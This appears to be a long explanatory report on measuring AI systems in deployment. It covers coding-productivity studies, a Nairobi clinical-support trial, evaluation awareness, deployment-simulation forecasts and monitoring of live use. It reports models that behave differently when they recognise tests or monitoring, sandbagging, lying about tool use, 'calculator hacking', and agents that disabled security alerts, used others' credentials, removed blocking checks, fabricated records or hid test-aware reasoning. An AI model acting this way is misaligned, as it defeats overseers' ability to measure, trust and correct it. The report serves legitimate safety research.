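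A target for pull requests gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues found no sign of this, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12% and not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones. The difference may help explain why METR's first trial, which used mature projects, found no benefit.

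The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

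Because volume also grew, the number of pull requests without human review rose more than the percentages suggest. Before the increase, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. For every 100 pull requests it had then, the company later had 310, and about 99 of those had no human review. The company had chosen to measure the number of merged pull requests, which does not show how many were reviewed.

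Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes after merging them, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss security flaws, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain in a few years. The study also covers one company that favoured AI and set no limit on spending, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

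### From code to releases and downloads

Merged code still has to become software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits, the individual changes saved to a project, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. But according to MIT Sloan, the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

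Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula for such cases, with equal weights on AI effort A and human effort H, output is:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1, output (Y) also starts at 1. Raising A to 2.8 while H stays the same raises output by only 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but output has a ceiling under any such formula unless human effort also rises or AI takes over more of the human steps.

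The apparent benefit of AI coding tools depends heavily on what is measured. Quartz (2026) reports that the latest tools produced 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers an earlier period and uses a different method, estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. None of these figures measures whether the software is more valuable. Total app use may also have stayed flat because people have limited time for apps, and a program written for a company's own staff may be valuable without appearing in any marketplace.

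### How reliance grows

The METR developers who refused to work without AI had come to rely on it. Such reliance is reasonable if the tool saves time and someone still catches its mistakes. But people may check less as they get used to good results, or because they have too much to check.

Suppose a tool makes an error in 10% of its outputs and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 2 errors per 100 outputs get through. A better version makes errors in 5% of its outputs, but the reviewers now read less carefully and catch only half of them. The number that get through rises to 2.5 per 100, although a test of the model alone would show that the error rate had halved.

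Studies disagree about whether developers already check AI-written code less than other code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with no established role in the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for code written without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points in review rates. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few people who submit many AI-written changes account for much of it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review declined for all code, and AI-written pull requests were as likely to get a human review as others by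 the same author in the same month.

### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship treat most patients. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes and decisions during a visit. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow mark offers optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but may still ignore the advice.

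The first version, in 2024, worked only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team examined 100 of these cases and found no harmful advice. Penda then built a second version that ran automatically, and in January 2025 gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other clinicians, the software recorded the alerts it would have shown but kept them hidden. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits with and without the tool.

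At first, the alerts made little difference. In both groups, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Researchers who watched clinicians at work found that the software slowed down when many people used it at once, a problem that had not appeared in testing. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late.

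Penda's engineers reduced the tool's average response time to less than three seconds. From March, colleagues coached clinicians individually, and managers showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the group without it.

Independent doctors rated the records of a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how many fewer errors they found in the group with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals.

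| Type of error | First month | After active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The underlying model was the same throughout, so the larger benefit probably came from how Penda introduced it. A study that ended after the first month would have found no clear effect on diagnosis or treatment. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and the intervals overlap. Penda also changed the prompts and software during the first month, and clinicians gained experience, so the study cannot show how much the coaching contributed.

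The clinicians seem to have learned from the tool rather than merely depended on it. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in their group and did not fall in the other group. But the doctors found a treatment error in about a third of visits where the final treatment check was green, so a clinician who relied on the green mark alone would have missed many problems.

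The doctors rated written records without seeing the patients. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could raise these ratings more than it improves care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. About 61% of patients did not respond to the calls. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its employees co-authored it.

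### Users with conflicting aims and users overlooked by developers

Some users want things the operator does not want to give them, such as refunds they are not entitled to. The employees who bargained with Anthropic's shop agent did so for fun, but a fraudster has more reason to persist.

Suppose an agent wrongly grants a refund for one in 1,000 wordings of a request. A company that tests 200 random wordings has an 82% chance of finding no failure. Fraudsters who try 1,000 have a 63% chance of finding one that works, which they can then reuse and share. As they do, the failure rate in deployment rises, although the agent has not changed. Importance weighting cannot predict this rate from the test results, because the mix of requests depends on which weaknesses people discover.

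One response is to limit what the agent can do, whatever a user persuades it to say. For example, a payment tool might refuse any refund above a fixed amount. The taxi company Lyft sends sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to human staff. It does not prescribe every step its AI agents take, because rigid scripts would stop them from handling situations the developers had not foreseen. Lorica reports this approach but gives no figures for how well it works. The approach also depends on having enough staff to examine the cases properly, as the overloaded code reviewers show.

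Other users have no conflict with the operator, but the system's design does not account for their circumstances. Penda had to stop AI Consult from asking for tests that its clinics could not perform and for details of patients' histories that its staff did not routinely collect. The advice may have been medically sound, but the clinicians could not act on it. They reported such problems in surveys and group discussions, and Penda controlled the prompts, so it could correct them. A clinic that buys a finished product may not be able to change the prompts.

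An average can hide poor results for a small group. In the customer-service tests with American participants, the agent succeeded about 11 percentage points less often with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English than with white speakers of Standard American English. If the Black speakers made up 5% of a shop's customers and the white speakers the rest, the overall success rate would be about 0.6 percentage points below the rate for the white speakers. The shop would have to measure the groups separately to notice the difference, and customers who gave up before finishing a request might not appear in its figures.

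## Models that recognise tests, and tests built from real use

A language model may recognise a test by how it differs from deployment, for instance when a request reads like an exam question or a simulated tool returns an odd result. It may then behave differently from how it would with a real user. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It matters most for alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance by obeying a restriction that makes its task harder. A model that recognises such a test may obey more than usual, whereas recognising a maths exam doesn't help it solve the problems.

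A model could also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that a model might underperform to improve its chances of being deployed or reduce monitoring. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

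### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

A model that can recognise a test may still work through one without considering whether it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses a model's ability to tell tests from deployment separately from its tendency to do so.

Researchers measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it records of conversations and asking which ones are tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who used 1,000 records from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, the highest of nine models. On records of agents at work it scored 0.95, compared with 0.996 for human reviewers. All the models labelled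 too many records as tests.

To measure propensity, researchers usually search the chain of thought (the working text that many models produce before they answer) for statements about being in a test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) did this for a stage of training in which the company's o3 model learned general skills by trial, error and reward. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

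They also counted metagaming, which they define as reasoning about oversight or scoring that is not part of the scenario's story. A model that reasons about possible hidden tests before submitting its code is metagaming, even if it never decides whether it is in training, a test or real use.

Searching a model's chain of thought won't show that the model recognised a test if it never wrote that down. *where we are on evaluation awareness* cites Anthropic's Mythos as a recent model that acted on such recognition without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* looks for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity instead, and alters that activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

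A falling count is hard to interpret without such a check. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found written awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or written about them less often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had the same difficulty with a test that tempts a model to falsify records. Between the end of the training stage they studied and o3's release, metagaming on this test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the released model behaved well for the intended reasons or had learned not to write down its metagaming.

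### How recognition distorts a test score

Suppose a model breaks a rule 2% of the time when it takes a case to be a test and 10% of the time otherwise. It recognises 80% of the test cases, so its measured rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. In deployment it mistakes 5% of cases for tests, so its real rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%.

Researchers who knew which cases the model had recognised could correct the score by importance weighting, counting each unrecognised case more heavily. This correction becomes inaccurate when the model recognises a test without writing that it has. If the model mentions the test in only half of the cases it recognises, the researchers will classify 60 of every 100 test cases as unrecognised, although the model recognised 40 of them. It breaks the rule in about 4.7% of the 60 cases, and the corrected estimate is about 4.6%, less than half the real rate.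 If the model recognises every test case, the correction is impossible because there are no unrecognised cases to weight.

This example assumes that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, as many researchers expected. A model may behave worse if it misjudges what the test rewards.

### Six models that did worse in a test than in live use

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test checks whether an agent respects the warnings it meets during a long task. The news site Infobae, which reported the study's figures, says the real-use cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

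All six models had lower success rates in the test than in live use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of live cases, their reasoning included a statement that they were being evaluated.

Success depended strongly on what a model thought the test was for. Overall, 46.1% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 61.3% when the model's reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when it named the contrary aim of resisting prompt injection. Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a file or web page, and an agent resists them by ignoring those instructions. Genuine warnings can also appear in files or tool output, so an agent that suspects an attack may ignore a warning it should have respected.

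These percentages alone do not show that wrong guesses cause failures, since a confusing case could cause both the wrong guess and the failure. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models about the test. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct aim or an incorrect one shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

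The comparison with live use is weaker evidence than this experiment. The researchers could match test cases to live cases only roughly, and the live warnings may have been clearer or easier to follow. Six models are also too few to show how the gap varies between models. The experiment stayed within one test, so it avoids the matching problem, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from wrong guesses. If every test attempt had succeeded as often as those with the right guess, the overall success rate would have risen by about 15 points, while the largest gap was 37.4 points. But the models with the largest gaps also stated a wrong aim most often, so the effect on them may have been larger than this average suggests.

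In a December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI notes that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in live use. A developer could therefore still use the test to help choose between two models, but it would give a poor estimate of how often either ignores warnings in practice.

### Evidence from other laboratories

Earlier work supports the expectation that models behave better when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being evaluated and decreased when they added it.

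The effect can differ greatly between versions of a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without this line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line may also have hinted at the test's aim, since it mentioned behaviour. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task, so its restraint on the first task is weak evidence of honesty elsewhere.

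Monitoring can have a similar effect to testing. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. The models' average rates of following the rule differed depending on whether the prompt said that someone might monitor the answers or that nobody would. The gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across the models. Models with larger gaps often cited the prospect of retraining as a reason to follow the rule.

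Other results point the opposite way. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do things it had refused by telling it that it would be graded and placing a grader in plain view.

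A model's behaviour may depend on what it expects a grader to reward, which would explain all these results. The right answer to a test of deception is often easy to guess, so recognising the test improves behaviour. The aim of a test about warnings is easier to mistake, and the specially trained Claude had learned to associate grading with cheating. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* provides further evidence from Qwen3-32B. The model's reasoning sometimes treated a request as a test of its abilities and sometimes as a test of its limits, and it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its abilities. If this explanation is correct, a developer who knows only that a model recognised a test cannot tell whether the score is too high or too low.

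### Tests that continue real conversations

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey, lists several remedies. Developers can make tests resemble deployment, limit what models learn about evaluations in training, or suppress awareness directly. Deployment simulation takes the first approach by having an unreleased model continue real conversations that users had with an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it at OpenAI. For GPT-5.4, which continued conversations with GPT-5.2, the procedure was:

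1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply, in surroundings as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for every kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
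5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with GPT-5.4. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

A real person wrote the user's messages in each conversation, so the method does not need a simulated user. Its weakness is that GPT-5.4 writes only one reply, so the method does not show how the user would have responded. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments that simulated several turns.

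The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. A GPT-5 model graded replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed or harmful content, such as help with violent crime, and most of the others involved misleading the user, for example by inventing a tool's result. The conversations came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers also left out business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

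Real conversations contained far fewer signs of testing than ordinary evaluations. When asked to classify records, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from each ordinary evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. It relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

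Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of samples from ordinary evaluations, depending on the evaluation. GPT-5.2 stated in 0.018% of real conversations that it was in an alignment test. This is far below the 4.6% to 23.5% in Hsu and Arnesen's live cases, but those were coding sessions chosen because they resembled a safety test. For all three measures, the rate in simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

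### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with an existing OpenAI test made up of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave in real use. The comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content over three successive releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

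Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation would have been right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Counting the extremism errors is reasonable, because a developer cannot learn of an increase from a test that always returns zero. But they account for much of the difference between the two methods, and there were only 13 cases in total.

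The researchers had also planned a harder comparison, with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They scored both sets of forecasts by negative log-likelihood. If a forecast gives each reply a probability q of misbehaviour, and the grader flags K out of N replies, the score is:

−[K log q + (N − K) log(1 − q)] / N

A lower score is better, and the best possible forecast is q = K/N. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than a forecast that assumed no change from the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on average.

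The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
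| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast rate of 1.7 was too low by a factor of 21, and the rate tripled when it had been forecast to fall. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective test showed that the automated audit would have found it before that model's release. Finding a new kind of failure was therefore easier than forecasting how common it would be in a later model.

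The simulation did better where the rates changed most. Its forecast was closer to the real rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is of limited use to developers because they do not know before release which rates will change. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and real rates, across 60 forecasts for three releases. Much of this correlation probably arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

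The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, but not all of them were made before release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They later corrected errors in the figures used for comparison. The simulation's rate forecasts still scored better on average than those derived from the difficult prompts, but the researchers do not treat this result as confirmatory.

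### Errors from old conversations and from unfaithful surroundings

A forecast can be wrong because people bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulated surroundings differ from the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until after the release and had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment as well. Let F be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, S the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and R the real rate. Then:

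F / R = (F / S) × (S / R)

F/S measures the effect of using old conversations, because both simulations use the same model and surroundings. S/R measures the effect of the surroundings, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The two errors can partly cancel out. If old conversations multiply the forecast by 1.5 and the surroundings halve it, the result is 0.75 of the real rate, which is closer than the 0.5 that the surroundings alone would give.

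The surroundings caused most of the largest errors. With perfect surroundings, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the surroundings must have contributed a factor of at least 8.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was generating replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since corrected this. Before a release, a developer could look for similar faults by having the old model continue its own conversations and comparing the results with its known rates. This would not reveal a fault that affects only the new model.

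Using old conversations also caused errors, though smaller ones. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues had sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of request, but now think the most recent conversations may give better forecasts. Neither choice covers tools or features introduced after the conversations took place.

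### Simulated tool responses

Agents' surroundings are the hardest to reproduce in a test. A coding session can include hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and online services. Reconstructing all of these as they were is often impractical, and an unreleased model with access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues had another language model write the response that each tool would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no additional information. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had:

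- the original session, so that it could repeat a recorded response to an identical call
- a copy of the code from the time of the session, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

This result has limits. The researchers used only sessions for which they had the complete code. They also refined the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against the same judge, although they strengthened the judge too. A more capable model may notice signs that GPT-5.4 missed. OpenAI warned in December that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that a situation is artificial even when the task comes from real use.

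As with other simulator errors, longer sessions are more likely to contain a noticeable inconsistency. The recorded session also becomes less useful when the new model acts differently from the old one, because the simulator then has to generate more of the responses itself.

A test may mislead even if the model mistakes it for real use. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a realistic test in which a model designs a company's security infrastructure. If the company then deploys the model in a different security role, the test has measured behaviour in the wrong setting.

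### OpenAI's three ways of measuring alignment

OpenAI's December account describes deployment simulation as one part of a wider set of measurements. The company also uses fixed tests to compare models on known failures, such as bypassing a restriction or concealing an obstacle from the user. These tests make it easy to see whether a new model is worse than an earlier one in some respect, but a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

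OpenAI also observes models during training and in use, including when its own researchers use them. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Observation can reveal misunderstandings that no test designer had thought of, but differences in users and tasks make it hard to compare models. Also, when a safeguard blocks an action, nobody can see what the agent would have done next. Deployment simulation makes comparisons easier by giving each model the same conversations.

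OpenAI uses auditor agents with large amounts of computing power to look for failures that are rare or too dangerous to risk in deployment. An auditor changes a task or its surroundings, observes how the model responds, and adapts its next attempt. These audits have found models that used other people's credentials to complete a task, removed checks that blocked them, and fabricated records to replace lost data without telling the user.

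According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the results of such audits depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often a failure occurs in real use. When an audit finds a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI verifies the failure and builds a new test for it.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot normally see a company's recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50%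 for guessing.

The grader used the model's chain of thought to identify misleading behaviour, but outsiders usually cannot read that either. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

An independent group could use public conversations to give models from several companies the same requests and learn roughly which failures are common in each. The method is too imprecise to detect small differences between models. It may also work less well for other companies' models, because WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT and the researchers checked the forecasts only against ChatGPT. Nobody has yet shown that a public collection can predict how coding agents behave.

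In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements giving four independent assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use, which public chats cannot show. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, from its published reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

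## Collecting evidence from live use

OpenAI could check its forecasts for GPT-5.4 only by measuring how the model behaved after release. Developers get such measurements from ratings, records of users' actions, experiments, visits and incident reports. Each of these methods misses some people and either takes users' time, reduces their privacy or puts their safety at risk.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drawing on 2025 workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. The survey found wide agreement that organisations should monitor deployed systems, but few validated methods for doing it. The workshop comments come from notes, and they show which difficulties practitioners meet but not how common each one is.

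### Ratings and complaints

The simplest way to learn what users think is to ask them. A chat product may show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, or a short survey at the end of a conversation. A complaint form lets users explain what went wrong. Few people respond, and those who do are not typical of all users. One workshop participant warned that people would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them.

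Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 5% of the satisfied users leave a rating and 20% of the dissatisfied ones do, the product receives 40 good ratings and 40 bad ones. The ratings show 50% satisfaction when the true figure is 80%. In general, if s is the true share of satisfied users and dissatisfied users are k times as likely to leave a rating, the share of good ratings is:

s / (s + k(1 − s))

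Here k is 4. If a redesigned button lowers k to 2, the share of good ratings rises to 67% even though users are no happier. A developer could still compare two versions if k stayed the same, but a new version may attract different users or change who responds.

In this example, 920 people gave no rating, so the true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 4%, if all of them were dissatisfied, to 96%, if all were satisfied. The developer can narrow this range by choosing some of these users at random and pressing them for an answer. Many will still not reply. When Penda Health telephoned its patients, about 61% did not respond.

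Users also cannot rate errors they don't notice. In the customer-service tests with human participants, people judged most of the failed conversations to be successful. Complaints also miss problems. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people stay silent when reporting is too burdensome or when they don't know they can do it. Some of the people affected, such as job applicants rejected by screening software, never use the product and are never shown a feedback button.

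Surveys interrupt people, and a useful complaint often includes the conversation it concerns, which the user may prefer to keep private.

### What users do

A product can also record whether users accept a suggestion, edit it, ask again or give up. These signals cover people who don't answer surveys, but the developer has to guess what each signal means. A user may ask for a second answer because they disliked the first or just want another idea. Accepting code unchanged could mean that the user found it correct or didn't read it.

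Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how misleading a single signal can be. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, normally asks users to approve each action. Users can turn on automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent while it works. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. On its own, this suggests that experienced users stop checking. But they also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

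Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but the company notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may also come from other users leaving, since people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to stay.

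Users sometimes interrupt an agent even when it hasn't failed. Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, so counting every interruption as a failure would misclassify at least these 14%.

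Measurements from live use can also change because the users change. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suspects that the new users, and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work, explain much of the fall. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

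Anthropic compares these times with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. It infers that users allow models less independence than the models could handle. The comparison only weakly supports this, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, and a model may do the same work in minutes.

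Recording users' behaviour takes none of their time, so they may not realise it is happening. The records can show how someone works, and an employer could use them to judge staff.

### Analysing conversations without reading them

Conversations explain more than clicks do, but nobody can read millions of them, and users may not want a company's staff to read any. *Clio* (2024) presents a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without human readers. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes the main steps:

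1. A language model notes some feature of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. The system groups similar notes into clusters.
3. It removes clusters that contain too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users.
4. A model checks the summary of each remaining cluster for private information. It gives a grade from 1, for direct identifiers such as names, to 5, for only general details.

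The minimum cluster size protects the privacy of people with unusual requests, but it also hides unusual failures. If a model gives the same dangerous advice in 30 out of a million conversations, those conversations will not form a cluster large enough for analysts to see. Lowering the minimum would reveal more failures but weaken the privacy protection. Finding rare failures therefore requires a grader that looks for them specifically, or a report from someone who noticed one.

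The minimum also works only if the conversations in a cluster come from different people. An attacker could write dozens of similar conversations from several accounts, so that a victim's conversation landed in a cluster where all the others were the attacker's. The victim's privacy would then depend on the instructions to leave out personal details and on the final check. *CLIOPATRA* studies how to extract private information from summaries like these, so companies should be careful about publishing them.

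Anthropic used its privacy-preserving tools to examine 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions of agents that customers had built on its models. Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, that 73% had a human involved in some way, and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic checked and found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of human oversight as upper bounds.

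In the study, many of the riskiest clusters of production traffic appeared to be security evaluations run by customers. Anthropic also could not tell whether the trades that some agents ordered took place. A count of risky actions in the logs may therefore overstate how many had real consequences. Customers may also have someone review an agent's work in a program that Anthropic cannot see.

The unit counted also affects the results. If one agent makes 200 calls per task and another makes 5, and both complete the same number of tasks, the first accounts for 98% of the calls. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, but it may be a smaller share of tasks because programming agents make many calls. Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people avoids this problem by counting whole sessions, but it covers only one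 product.

### Correcting an automated grader

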